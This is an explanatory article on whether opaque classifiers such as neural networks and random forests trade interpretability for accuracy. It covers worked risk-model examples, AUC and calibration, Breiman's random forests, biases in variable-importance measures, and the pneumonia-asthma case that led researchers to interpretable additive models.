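# The black-box critique of neural networks and random forests: is accuracy bought at the cost of interpretability?

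## The critique and the models it is aimed at

The black-box critique is an objection to using certain classifiers in decisions about people. A classifier is a computer model, trained on past cases with known outcomes, that assigns a new case to a category such as "will repay" or "will default". The critique's main targets are neural networks, which pass data through layers of weighted sums, and random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees. Both often classify well, but neither comes with an account of its predictions that a person could follow from input to result. Critics call such models black boxes, and they also use the term for simpler models that their owners keep secret.

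People who make this critique usually also believe that the accuracy of these models requires giving up interpretability, so anyone who insists on a readable model must accept more errors. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) treat this belief as common background in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, where they describe deep neural networks as models in which predictive accuracy takes priority over explanatory insight.

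### Four separate claims

The critique, together with the usual reply to it, contains four claims:

- Neural networks, random forests and similar models are opaque.
- People who act on a prediction, or who are subject to it, need an explanation of it.
- Opaque models are more accurate than models that a person can read.
- A separate method can recover an explanation after an opaque model has made its prediction.

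A person can accept some of these four claims and reject the rest, and the supposed trade-off depends on how they combine. If a readable model predicts just as well on some problem, choosing it sacrifices no accuracy. If a method applied afterwards gives a true account of an opaque model, a hospital can have both accuracy and an explanation. People have to choose between the two only when the opaque model is more accurate and no true account of it is available. Each of the ten cases below, from medicine, criminal justice, lending, marketing and imaging, tests one or more of the claims.

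Few people dispute that the models are opaque, in the sense that nobody can read them. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) defend ways of using random forests and deep neural networks in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, but they still count both as black boxes. Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist who develops deep learning systems for reading mammograms, goes further and calls the black box problem "a myth" in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*. She argues that methods exist for interpreting the results, and that doctors already work with technologies they do not understand. Neither reason makes the network itself readable, since she relies on explanations recovered afterwards and denies that doctors need to understand the mechanism.

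That need is the most contested of the four. Hatherley and colleagues describe three worries identified by the philosopher Maya Krishnan. A clinician who cannot follow a model's reasoning may have no justification for accepting its recommendation, no way to notice that bias has corrupted it, and no rational way to settle a disagreement with it. The ethicist Alex John London argues that medicine has always relied on treatments whose mechanism nobody understands, provided that trials show they work, and that preferring a less accurate model puts patients at risk. Opponents answer that the results of drug trials carry over to new settings better than the results of model tests. They cite a network for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but was later used in a hospital in Thailand, where many photographs were too poorly lit for it to grade.

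Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, collected 34 publications that argue for or against the need for explainability. They found no consensus and no drift towards either side over the six years those publications span. They reply to the Thai example that a clinician can check what data a model was trained on without an explanation for each output, and that a reasonable-sounding explanation can accompany a wrong answer. This reply seems right about poorly lit photographs, but it is less convincing for a model that has picked up a misleading pattern in its training data, because a list of the patients' ages and hospitals might show nothing wrong.

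### One patient, three models

This example uses an invented patient and invented numbers. A woman of 70 with low blood pressure comes to hospital with a serious infection, and the task is to predict whether she will die within thirty days. The data are tabular, with one row per patient and one column per variable. The two variables are age, counted in decades above 50 (2 for her), and low blood pressure, coded 1 if present and 0 if not.

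Logistic regression adds up weighted variables and turns the sum into a probability. Suppose that training has produced this formula:

score = −4 + 0.6 × age + 1.5 × low pressure

Her score is −4 + 1.2 + 1.5 = −1.3. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), converts any score into a number between 0 and 1, and here it gives 0.21, a 21% risk of death. A reader can follow every step and interpret each weight separately. For every patient, each extra decade multiplies the odds of death (the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving) by e^0.6, about 1.8, and low blood pressure multiplies them by e^1.5, about 4.5. The formula does not show whether raising her blood pressure would save her, because the weights reflect associations in past data rather than causes.

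A decision tree splits the patients by one variable at a time. Suppose the first split separates patients with low pressure from the others, and the second divides the low-pressure group at age 65. In the training data, 24% of the low-pressure patients over 65 died, against 9% of the younger ones. The woman therefore gets 24%, and her low pressure and age fully explain the prediction. The tree's weakness is that its predictions jump at the thresholds. A patient a year below the age threshold gets 9% instead of 24%, a difference no doctor would believe. Jeremy Wyatt and the statistician Douglas Altman objected to such cut-offs in a 1995 BMJ commentary, *Prognostic models*. They gave the example of a melanoma 3.9 mm thick, whose outlook can hardly differ much from that of one 4 mm thick.

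A neural network puts further weighted sums between the input and the output. The smallest useful one for this patient has two of these intermediate units, which the field calls hidden units, and each of them passes its sum through the same logistic function:

- Hidden unit A: −2 + 1.5 × age − 1.0 × low pressure. For her the sum is 0, which becomes 0.50.
- Hidden unit B: 1 − 0.8 × age + 2.6 × low pressure. For her the sum is 2.0, which becomes 0.88.
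- Output: −3.5 + 1.2 × A + 1.8 × B. For her the sum is about −1.3, which becomes 0.21.

The answer is again 21%, and anyone can check it with a calculator because the network has only nine numbers. But none of them has a medical meaning. Unit A, for example, rises with age and falls with low blood pressure, a combination medicine has no name for. No single weight gives the effect of low blood pressure either. To find it, a reader has to run the network with and without low blood pressure, and the result depends on the patient. Low blood pressure roughly doubles the odds of death at age 70 but multiplies them by only 1.4 at age 50. This flexibility is the network's advantage, because real risks may well interact this way, but it also makes the network hard to read.

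A simple neural network differs from logistic regression only in its hidden layer. Dybowski and Gant (2001), in *Clinical applications of artificial neural networks*, point out that a network with no hidden units and a logistic output, trained with the usual error function, is equivalent to logistic regression. Larger networks add more hidden layers, each taking the previous layer's outputs as inputs, and have thousands or millions of weights. A random forest is also hard to interpret because, although each tree is readable alone, the forest's prediction is an average over hundreds of them.

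### Measuring accuracy: AUC and calibration

Testing whether opaque models are more accurate requires a measure of accuracy. The most common one for risk predictions is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model gives five patients risks of death of 60%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the patients at 60% and 30% die. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives six pairs. The patient who died had the higher predicted risk in every pair except the one matching the patient at 30% with the survivor at 40%, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

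The AUC depends only on how the predictions rank patients, so it does not measure whether the predicted percentages are right. If all five predictions were halved, the AUC would still be 0.83, but the average predicted risk would be 16%, while 40% of the patients died. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. *Prognostic models* gives the simplest form of the test, which is that 40% of patients with a predicted mortality of 40% should die. Checking this takes far more than five patients. A doctor deciding whether a risk justifies a dangerous operation depends more on calibration than on ranking. A model can be better than another on one measure and worse on the other, so calling it "more accurate" is incomplete without naming the measure.

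### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

An interpretable model is one whose workings a person can read and check. The two-variable regression and the small tree are both interpretable, since the formula or the diagram is itself the explanation. A post hoc explanation is an account of a black box's prediction that a separate method produces afterwards. Its faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computed.

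An explanation of the small network can be accurate for one patient and wrong for another. Suppose a method changes the woman's blood pressure from low to normal, which lowers the network's output from 21% to 12%, and reports that low pressure doubled her odds of death. That report is correct for her but would be wrong for a patient of 50. Someone could instead train a logistic regression to imitate the network's outputs over many patients and then read the regression's weights. But that regression has only one weight for low pressure at all ages, so however sensible that weight looks, it must misstate the network's behaviour for many of the patients.

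An explanation can look sensible without being at all faithful to the model it describes. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a system in which one model learned to choose actions and another learned to put the strategy into words by imitating human players' explanations. Those words could sound right whether or not they described how the system chose. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist and a leading critic of black boxes, holds that an explanation completely faithful to a model would be the model itself. Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations are approximations but deny that this makes them useless. They note that human experts also give reasons that may not match how they reached a judgement, and that patients rely on those reasons every day. The comparison is fair as far as it goes, though patients can ask a doctor further questions, which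 they can't do with a heat map.

### What makes a model opaque

"Readable" has so far meant several things, and Lipton separates three of them. *Simulatability* means that a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. *Decomposability* means that each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* means that people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution. By these standards the nine-number network is simulatable but not decomposable. Billa and colleagues sort models by the same scheme and list logistic regression under decomposability and decision trees under simulatability.

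A harder comparison, between a logistic regression with 500 variables and a tree with four splits, shows why the labels matter. Anyone can simulate the tree, because no patient passes through more than four splits. The regression is too large for anyone to hold in mind. It requires 500 multiplications and as many additions for each patient, which takes well over an hour at five seconds per operation.

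The regression does better on decomposability, but only if the reader understands what its 500 inputs mean. Even then, the weights can be misleading. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. With 500 overlapping variables, a reader who takes each weight at face value will sometimes get the direction of an association wrong. A split in the tree is easier to put into words, but it also depends on which other variables were available to split on.

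The regression is more algorithmically transparent than the tree. Its training is well understood and reaches the same solution wherever the search begins. The usual method of growing a tree picks the best available split at each step without looking ahead, and a modest change in the training data can alter the first split and everything beneath it. Lipton concludes that neither linear models nor trees are inherently interpretable, and that a compact neural network can be more transparent than an unwieldy rule list or a very deep tree. Simulatability and decomposability matter most to someone checking a single patient's prediction, and the tree with four splits is clearly better on both.

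Large neural networks fail on all three counts. Hatherley and colleagues describe the main failures with two terms from the philosopher and computer scientist Anders Søgaard. *Inference opacity* means that experts cannot tell by inspection why an input leads to an output, which happens once a model has more parameters than a person can keep in mind. *Training opacity* means that they cannot tell how the data produced the parameters. Even the order of the training examples can change the result.

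All of these are properties of the model or its training. In a 2016 article on opacity in machine learning, the sociologist Jenna Burrell also considered the people around the model and named three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or a state, the lack of technical training among those affected, and the complexity of the model itself. Publishing the model ends the secrecy, and teaching helps with the lack of training, but even an expert with the full code cannot read a network with a million weights. Secrecy can also reverse the ranking of the 500-variable regression and the four-split tree. If a company keeps the tree to itself and a hospital publishes the regression, the tree is a black box to the person it classifies, while the regression is only laborious to read. A complaint about a "black box" may therefore have nothing to do with neural networks, and replacing a network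 with a simpler model will not always resolve it.

### How the complaint entered medicine

Neural networks had few medical uses until the mid-1980s, when the back-propagation algorithm gave researchers a practical way to train networks with hidden layers. Dybowski (2000), in *Neural computation in medicine*, counted 2 articles about neural networks from 1990 and 473 from 1998 in Medline, the main index of medical research. The black-box complaint goes back at least to 1990, when Anna Hart and Jeremy Wyatt drew on a study of neural networks to ask how anyone should evaluate "black-boxes" as medical decision aids. In 1996 Jack Tu, a physician and health researcher, compared networks with logistic regression. He credited networks with detecting complicated relationships that nobody had specified in advance, but listed as drawbacks their black-box character, their greater computing demands and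 their tendency to fit random noise in the training data.

The objection at this stage was practical and partly legal. *Prognostic models* tried to explain why doctors ignored most of the hundreds of prediction models that journals published each year. One of Wyatt and Altman's conditions for using a model was that its structure should be apparent and its predictions should make sense to the doctor. Only then, they argued, would a court in a negligence case treat the doctor as a "learned intermediary" who had exercised judgement. They considered neural networks less suitable for that reason. They also argued, less persuasively today, that doctors would prefer a printed tree to anything that required typing data into a computer.

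Some researchers responded by opening up very small networks. *Epidemiologic interpretation of artificial neural networks* examines networks with two inputs, both strong predictors of disease, and zero, three or five hidden units. It maps the regions of the input space that each network assigned to patients and to healthy controls. Five hidden units seemed to be enough to separate the two groups fully, but three were not. Such maps can be drawn for two inputs but not for fifty. Dybowski instead considered what the model was for. Doctors generally approve the use of a statistical model, and monitor it, if careful testing shows that it predicts well over a wide range of patients, and he saw no reason to treat a network differently. But he agreed that a mass of uninterpretable weights is a real obstacle when the aim is to learn something new about a disease.

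Wyatt also challenged the assumption that neural networks were more accurate. In a passage from 1995 that Dybowski and Gant quote, he cited StatLog, a large European project that had compared five neural methods with 19 statistical and decision-tree methods on 22 data sets. A neural method came first on only one, a set of DNA sequences, while traditional statistical methods came first on 15, including all three medical sets. In the project's own report, Michie and colleagues were more favourable, finding that carefully trained networks were the best or close to the best in nearly all cases. Both statements can be true, since a method can often rank near the top but rarely come first. But doctors have little reason to accept an opaque model that only matches simpler ones.

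*Predicting mortality after coronary artery bypass surgery* (Tu, Weinstein and McNeil, 1998) also compared a neural network with a simpler model, a logistic regression without interaction terms. The researchers stopped the network's training early so that it would predict better for new patients. On patients from 1993 whose data had not been used to train either model, the network had an AUC of 0.78 and the regression 0.77, a difference well within chance. The two models' predictions had a correlation of 0.95, and the researchers concluded that both had learned similar relationships. For these patients, the hidden layer made the model harder to interpret with almost no gain in accuracy. Such results are not limited to the small networks of the 1990s. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2026) compared neural networks with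 additive models, which sum one readable curve per variable, and found no consistent winner across 430 datasets.

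## Random forests and Breiman's medical examples

Random forests provided stronger evidence for a trade-off than the small neural networks of the 1990s. The statistician Leo Breiman set out the method in *Random Forests* (2001). In an essay published the same year, he used medical data to argue that accuracy and simplicity conflict and that accuracy should come first.

### Building a forest

Suppose the training data cover 1,000 patients and 20 variables. The procedure is as follows:

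1. Draw a *bootstrap sample*: pick a patient at random, put the patient back, and repeat until the sample has 1,000 entries. Any given patient has a chance of (1 − 1/1000)^1000, or about 37%, of never coming up, so the sample contains about 632 different patients, some of them several times. The rest are "out of bag" for this tree.
2. Grow a tree on the sample. At each split, choose a few variables at random, say 4 of the 20, and use the best split that those few offer.
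3. Repeat both steps until there are several hundred trees.
4. Run each new patient through every tree and predict the category that gets the most votes.

Averaging helps because single trees are unstable. Breiman found that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error rate. A tree's prediction for a particular patient therefore depends partly on luck. Let s² be the variance of that prediction from one training sample to another, and let ρ be the correlation between the predictions of two trees. The sum of B predictions has a variance made up of B terms of s² and B(B − 1) terms of ρs². Dividing by B² gives the variance of their average:

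variance = ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/B

Suppose one tree's predicted risk has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so s² is 100, and trees grown on different bootstrap samples have a correlation of 0.6. The average of 100 trees then has a variance of 60 + 0.4 = 60.4 and a standard deviation of 7.8 points. Growing 1,000 trees would hardly help, because the first term does not depend on the number of trees. Choosing variables at random reduces that term by keeping the same strong variable from heading every tree. This might lower the correlation to 0.3 while making each tree slightly worse, with an s² of 110. The variance would then be 33 + 0.8 = 33.8 and the standard deviation 5.8 points, though averaging would not reduce errors that all the trees share.

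The same step makes the forest unreadable. For the woman of 70 with a serious infection, the single tree's prediction was based on her low blood pressure and her age, which was over 65. In a forest, one tree might split patients at age 62 and another at 68, and a third might start with kidney function because blood pressure was not among the variables available for its first split. Averaging turns the implausible jump at 65 into a gradual rise. But no single threshold or path explains the result any more, and the differences between trees that lower ρ also prevent anyone from summarising them as one tree.

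### Breiman's case for accuracy first

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided statisticians into two cultures. Data modellers, by his estimate 98% of the profession, assume that a formula such as logistic regression generated the data, and they estimate its weights. Algorithmic modellers treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts new cases well. Breiman objected that the data modellers' conclusions are about the formula, and may be wrong if the formula describes nature badly. The standard tests often miss a bad formula. In his simulation with seven variables, they did not reject a linear model until the true relationship was extremely nonlinear. Several formulas can also fit the data equally well but imply that different variables matter, which he called the Rashomon effect. He therefore preferred to judge a model by its accuracy on cases kept out of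 training.

Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He had once shown a group of Colorado judges a large tree about delays in criminal trials. One split set a slow district apart, and on his way out he heard one judge tell another that he had always suspected that district. Forests got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. They had lower error rates than single trees on all ten data sets he tried, but the gain varied greatly. The error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4% for recognising printed letters and from 5.9% to 2.9% for breast cancer. For diabetes it fell only from 25.3% to 24.2%, or about one fewer error per hundred patients. Choosing the best readable model over a forest may lose less accuracy than these figures suggest, because they compare forests only with single trees.

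Breiman concluded that simple, interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors, but he argued that it was wrong to frame the problem as a choice between accuracy and interpretability. In his view, people want a readable model because they want information about how the inputs relate to the outcome, and a more accurate model may contain better information even if nobody can read it directly. His advice "to go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why" therefore depends on post hoc methods.

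### Getting information out of a forest

Breiman's main tool was permutation importance, the loss of accuracy when one variable's values are shuffled. Suppose a forest classifies 88 of 100 patients correctly. Shuffling the column for albumin, a blood protein, gives each patient another patient's albumin value but leaves their other values unchanged. If the forest then classifies only 76 correctly, the importance of albumin is 12 percentage points. If shuffling the column for sex instead lowers the count to 87, the importance of sex is 1 point. In practice, the calculation measures each tree's loss on its out-of-bag patients, who were not used to grow that tree, and averages the losses over all trees.

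A *partial dependence plot* shows whether high albumin raises or lowers the risk, which an importance score does not. To draw one, an analyst sets albumin to the same value for every patient, keeps their other values unchanged and averages the forest's predictions, then repeats this for other albumin values. If three patients have predicted risks of death of 60%, 50% and 40% with albumin set to 2, the plot is at 50% for that value. If their predicted risks are 15%, 10% and 5% with albumin set to 4, the plot falls to 10%.

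A partial dependence plot shows an average, which can hide opposite effects. If a higher drug dose raises one patient's predicted risk from 10% to 30% and lowers another's from 30% to 10%, the plot is flat at 20%. *Individual conditional expectation* plots avoid this by drawing a separate line for each patient. Permutation importance also summarises a whole data set, so it doesn't explain any one patient's prediction.

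### Hepatitis, liver disorders and lymphoma

Breiman's first example concerned 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 died, with 19 variables for each. Predicting that everyone survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Over 100 runs, each with a random tenth of the patients held out, the average error rate was 17.4% for logistic regression and 12.3% for the random forest, equivalent to about 27 and 19 mistakes in 155 patients.

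The two methods also identified different variables as most important. Variables 7 and 11 had the largest weights in the regression relative to their uncertainty, but a regression on those two alone had an error rate of 22.9%, worse than predicting survival for everyone. In the forest, variables 12 and 17 had by far the highest permutation importance. A forest given either one alone had an error rate of 14.3%, and giving it both did not help because they were highly correlated. Breiman identified the variables only by number. The column order of the public data suggests that 7 and 11 are loss of appetite and spider-shaped blood vessels in the skin, while 12 and 17 are fluid in the abdomen and albumin level, both familiar indicators of a failing liver.

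The forest did well here, but the result gives less support to the idea that accuracy requires opacity. Breiman also ran a logistic regression on variable 12 alone, which had an error rate of 15.7%, lower than that of the regression on all 19 variables. This one-variable model, which anyone can read, made about five more mistakes than the full forest. Part of the forest's lead over the full regression came from the regression having to estimate 19 weights from only 32 deaths. The 15.7% may be slightly too low, since Breiman singled out the variable using the same patients. But the physician Peter Gregory had already listed variable 12 as one of four important variables before the forest was run.

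The second example used 345 records, each with five blood test results and a figure for daily alcohol consumption. Breiman described the outcome as the severity of liver malfunction. The forest's error rate was 28%. The tests for the enzymes alanine aminotransferase and gamma-glutamyl transpeptidase had the highest importance, followed by the test for a third enzyme. Breiman also used the forest to measure how similar patients were, and found two groups among the severe cases, one with high values on these three tests and one with low values. He believed he could not have discovered this with logistic regression.

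The outcome was almost certainly a label for splitting the data, not a diagnosis. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Liver Disorders* (1990) warns that many researchers have misread the seventh column as the presence or absence of disease. The company that collected the data had created that column to divide the records into training and test sets. Breiman listed the other six columns as his input variables, which leaves only the seventh for his outcome. Richard Forsyth, who donated the data, later wrote with McDermott in *Diagnosing a disorder in a classification benchmark* (2016) that most of the hundreds of papers using the data as a classification benchmark had misunderstood them. The forest may have found a real pattern in how the company divided its records, but the pattern was not liver disease. Held-out accuracy could not expose the mistake, because the held-out records had the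 same wrong label. The importance scores made the mistake harder to notice, because they ranked liver enzymes at the top, as a doctor would expect.

In the third example, Breiman ran a random forest on 81 lymphoma samples in three classes, using activity measurements for 4,682 genes. He said the error rate was low but gave no figure. The forest produced an importance score for every gene, with no need to discard variables first, and Breiman found the scores consistent with those from other algorithmic methods. He plotted the scores but did not name the top-scoring genes or test them on new samples.

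### The replies of Cox and Efron

In one of several responses to Breiman that the journal printed, David Cox, who had introduced the standard regression method for survival times, accepted that a purely empirical black box may be best for short-term tasks such as flood forecasting. But many predictions concern conditions unlike those in the data. He asked, for example, what would happen to cancer rates in the United States if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Past data address such a question only indirectly, and Cox thought that answers become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. He also suspected that weak data and poor study design limit conclusions more often than poor analysis does, and the liver data support this view.

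Bradley Efron, the inventor of the bootstrap, wrote that Breiman's essay looked at first glance like an argument "against parsimony and scientific insight". He warned that new methods always look better than old ones, because researchers can easily choose favourable examples or tune the older method less carefully. The 19-variable regression for hepatitis may be a case of this. Efron also doubted that prediction was usually enough. A post office needs only a method that reads addresses correctly, but most statistical studies aim to find causes. He asked in what sense variable 12 or 17 was "important" in the hepatitis data, since one or the other had appeared in 60% of his own repeated analyses and variable 19 in 59%.

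Breiman agreed with Cox about predictions for new conditions, and accepted simple models where data are scarce or the science is well understood. But he disagreed that every problem should start from such a model, especially in genetics or astronomy, where data sets had thousands of variables or billions of objects. He told Efron that the more accurately a model predicts, the more one can trust the variables it identifies as important, though he conceded that "importance" had no satisfactory theoretical definition.

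Efron returned to the subject 18 years later in his lecture slides *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution* (2019), where he described a forest for gene data that made only one error on 50 test cases. He called this promising for diagnosis but less so for scientific understanding. A forest can combine weak signals from many genes into a good prediction even when the data are too limited to show which genes are responsible. This is a good reason to doubt Breiman's answer, at least where there are thousands of variables and few patients.

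### Variables with many values

Importance scores can also mislead for reasons unrelated to the disease. In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) simulated 120 cases with a yes-or-no outcome and five variables. One variable was continuous and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 unordered categories. In the first simulations, none of the variables was related to the outcome, yet across 1,000 runs the standard forest selected those with many categories far more often. A variable with two categories can split the cases in only one way, while one with four can split them in seven ways and one with 20 in 524,287. With so many possible splits, at least one will probably seem to predict the outcome by chance.

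The worst affected measure was *Gini importance*, which adds up how much each variable's splits improve the separation of the classes. Permutation importance was right on average, with scores near zero for all five useless variables. But scores for the variables with many categories varied so much that one of them could easily rank first in any single analysis.

The researchers then made the two-category variable informative, so that the outcome occurred in 40% of one category and 60% of the other. Permutation importance in the standard forest ranked it first in only 41% of simulations, compared with 20% expected by chance. As a remedy, they chose the variable for each split by a significance test that allows for the number of categories, and they drew each tree's sample without replacement, because the duplicates in a bootstrap sample exaggerate chance associations. Together, these changes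 raised the success rate to 73%. With a stronger signal, 30% against 70%, the corrected forest also predicted better, with an error rate of 34% instead of 40%. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, later found a correction for Gini importance that takes little extra computing time.

### Correlated variables

A more serious problem arises when variables are correlated, as they nearly always are in medicine. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column creates records of pregnant men, so the importance score depends on the model's predictions for people who do not exist.

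To measure how correlation distorts importance scores, Hooker and Mentch generated 2,000 cases from a known formula that added up ten weighted variables. Five of the variables had a weight of 1, so their scores should have been equal. When two of these five had a correlation of 0.9, random forests and neural networks ranked that pair above the other three, and often above a variable with a weight of 1.2. An ordinary linear regression still gave the right order. Hooker and Mentch explain the difference by extrapolation. Shuffling a variable's values moves many cases into regions with no training data, where a linear model extends the same formula but a forest has to predict from distant cases. Predictions there can change a great deal even if the shuffled variable has no effect. Partial dependence plots have the same fault, because they assign every value of a variable to every patient.

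Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, found a second cause in the way trees grow. The first split considers each variable by itself, so a useless variable that is strongly correlated with an influential one looks almost as good. Choosing from a random subset of variables makes this worse, because the influential one is often left out. The researchers proposed shuffling a variable only among cases that are similar on the variables correlated with it. For example, if hospitals with more surgical complications have more deaths only because they treat sicker patients, one would swap complication rates only between hospitals whose patients are equally ill. In their simulations, this *conditional* importance came much closer to the true pattern, although correlated variables kept a small advantage.

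Another remedy is to shuffle or remove the variable and train a new model, so that the model never has to predict for impossible cases. Hooker and Mentch tried this on data about hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high by the standard measure but low after retraining, because other variables could largely replace it. Retraining takes more computing time, since every variable requires its own new model.

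*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that avoids retraining. It first transforms each variable so that its distribution is bell-shaped. It then predicts the variable from all the others, shuffles only the part that this prediction leaves unexplained, and converts the result back to the original scale. The shuffled values stay within the observed range and roughly preserve the correlations. On Hooker and Mentch's ten-variable formula, the new scores nearly matched the correct ones for linear models and neural networks but were more erratic for random forests. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the variables have a form of dependence called a Gaussian copula, which real data may not follow.

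Their results show that the problem also affects models that are not black boxes. They fitted a linear regression that included products of pairs of variables to 506 records of Boston house prices. Ordinary shuffling gave a zoning variable an importance of about 220, measured as added squared error, although the variance of the prices was 84. With restricted shuffling, the score fell to 0.72. A random forest on the same data was much less affected. Shapley values, which divide a single prediction among the variables, also went wrong for the regression, because calculating them involved absurd predictions such as a large negative price for one house.

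Unlike Breiman's measure, conditional shuffling and retraining measure what a variable adds once the others are known. In the hepatitis data, variables 12 and 17 would probably both score low, since each can stand in for the other, and a careless reader might conclude that neither matters. Breiman's measure gave both a high score, which is more useful to someone looking for signs of danger but doesn't show that one of the two is redundant. For a correlated pair, Hooker and Mentch recommend removing both variables together and retraining, because no score for a single variable shows what the two contribute jointly.

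## Pneumonia risk: a neural network set aside for an interpretable model

Breiman advised pursuing accuracy first and understanding afterwards. A few years earlier, researchers in Pittsburgh had done the opposite, choosing logistic regression over a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia, because nobody could check what the network had learned.

### The Pittsburgh project

The researchers, from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to cut the cost of treating pneumonia by identifying patients who could safely recover at home. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues wrote that the ideal model would need only a few findings and be simple enough for a physician to work out on paper. The project's clinicians wanted the death rate among patients the model labelled low-risk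 to be about 1%.

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods on 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals. They trained each model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352, using up to 46 variables. The neural network had eight hidden units and about 600 weights, while the smallest model, a logistic regression on nine variables, had ten weights.

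The researchers compared the models by the death rate among the patients each rated safest, not by AUC. Among the safest 30% according to each model, fewer than 1.5% had died. For groups of between 10% and 60% of patients, the eight models' death rates were within one percentage point of each other. Showing a reliable difference between the main regression and another model would have taken about 450,000 patients on average.

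On the 14,199 patients, the network's AUC was about 0.02 higher than that of logistic regression. Its lead looks larger in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, which reports AUCs of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for the regression on the project's second data set. Rich Caruana, a computer scientist, had worked on the original project.

Most of the second gap seems to come from a poor regression model. The figures match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which studied 2,287 patients treated in hospital or at home. A "dire outcome" meant death, a severe complication or an emergency admission to intensive care. The best network scored 0.863 on 686 test patients. The regression scored 0.774 after training on 1,601 patients, but 0.828 after training on 1,200 of them with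 slightly different software settings. More data should not make a model so much worse, and the researchers suspected that their method of selecting variables was to blame. A set of 35 readable rules scored 0.851, and chance could easily explain the difference between that score and the network's.

### The asthma rule

One of the project's methods learned rules such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk". According to Caruana and colleagues, it also learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients, which is the reverse of what doctors would expect.

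Patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. None of the 46 variables recorded intensive care, so a model could only link the lower death rate to asthma itself.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 6% of asthma patients die after intensive care, 20% would die if treated at home, and 11% of other patients die in hospital. A model trained on these records would correctly predict a 6% risk for asthma patients, lower than the 11% for other patients. A doctor who sent asthma patients home because of this prediction would expose them to the 20% risk. Testing the model on held-out patients would not reveal the problem, because those with asthma had also received intensive care.

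The 1997 study, whose patients had all been in hospital, explicitly assumed that a patient who is very unlikely to die in hospital is also very unlikely to die at home. That assumption fails here. Cooper and colleagues pointed out that a trial that sent pneumonia patients home at random would give better data but would be unethical.

The project's researchers reasoned that the network must have learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing the variable or retraining without asthma patients, but they worried that the network might contain similar patterns that nobody had found. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. They decided to go forward only with interpretable models such as logistic regression. The regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but correcting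 it required changing only one weight. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2017) generalized this into a rule that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a medical model before anyone uses it, even if its AUC is 0.95.

This history depends largely on Caruana's later accounts. The asthma rule isn't in the 1995 or 1997 report. In 2005 the project's researchers still presented a network as their best model and estimated the benefits of using it. But the asthma pattern itself is easy to confirm, because it reappeared when Caruana and colleagues reanalysed the data on the 14,199 patients.

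### Additive models with pairs of variables

For the new analysis, they wanted a model as accurate as the best black boxes and as easy to correct as a regression. They chose an additive model, which replaces each weighted variable in logistic regression with a curve:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + f₃(asthma) + …

The score is the logarithm of the odds of death. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so a positive value means a higher risk than usual.

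The model can also include a few terms that each depend on two variables, which a reader can view as heat maps. In the pneumonia data, the term for age and cancer was highest for the youngest cancer patients and fell with age, while for patients without cancer it rose with age. Separate curves for age and cancer could not represent this.

An example patient is an 86-year-old man with low blood pressure, fast breathing and a history of asthma. The baseline and the age score come from the published model, the other numbers are invented, and all remaining terms are zero.

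| Term | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Baseline (a risk of 10%) | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Low diastolic blood pressure | +0.70 |
| Fast breathing | +0.40 |
| Age and breathing rate together | +0.10 |
| Asthma | −0.30 |
| **Total** | **−0.95** |

A score of −0.95 corresponds to a 28% risk of death. Low blood pressure doubles his odds, and asthma multiplies them by 0.74.

The method for fitting the curves, which software now offers as the *explainable boosting machine*, uses many small trees:

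1. Give every patient the baseline score.
2. Grow a small tree that splits patients by age alone and predicts the errors that remain. If the model gives patients over 80 a risk of 10% but 18% of them died, the tree raises their score by a small part of the correction needed.
3. Do the same for the next variable, using the errors left after the age tree, and continue through all the variables. Then return to age and repeat the cycle many times.
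4. Add up all the age trees to get the age curve, and do the same for each of the other variables.
5. Rank all pairs of variables by how much of the remaining error they would explain. Add terms for the best few pairs, using trees that split on both variables.

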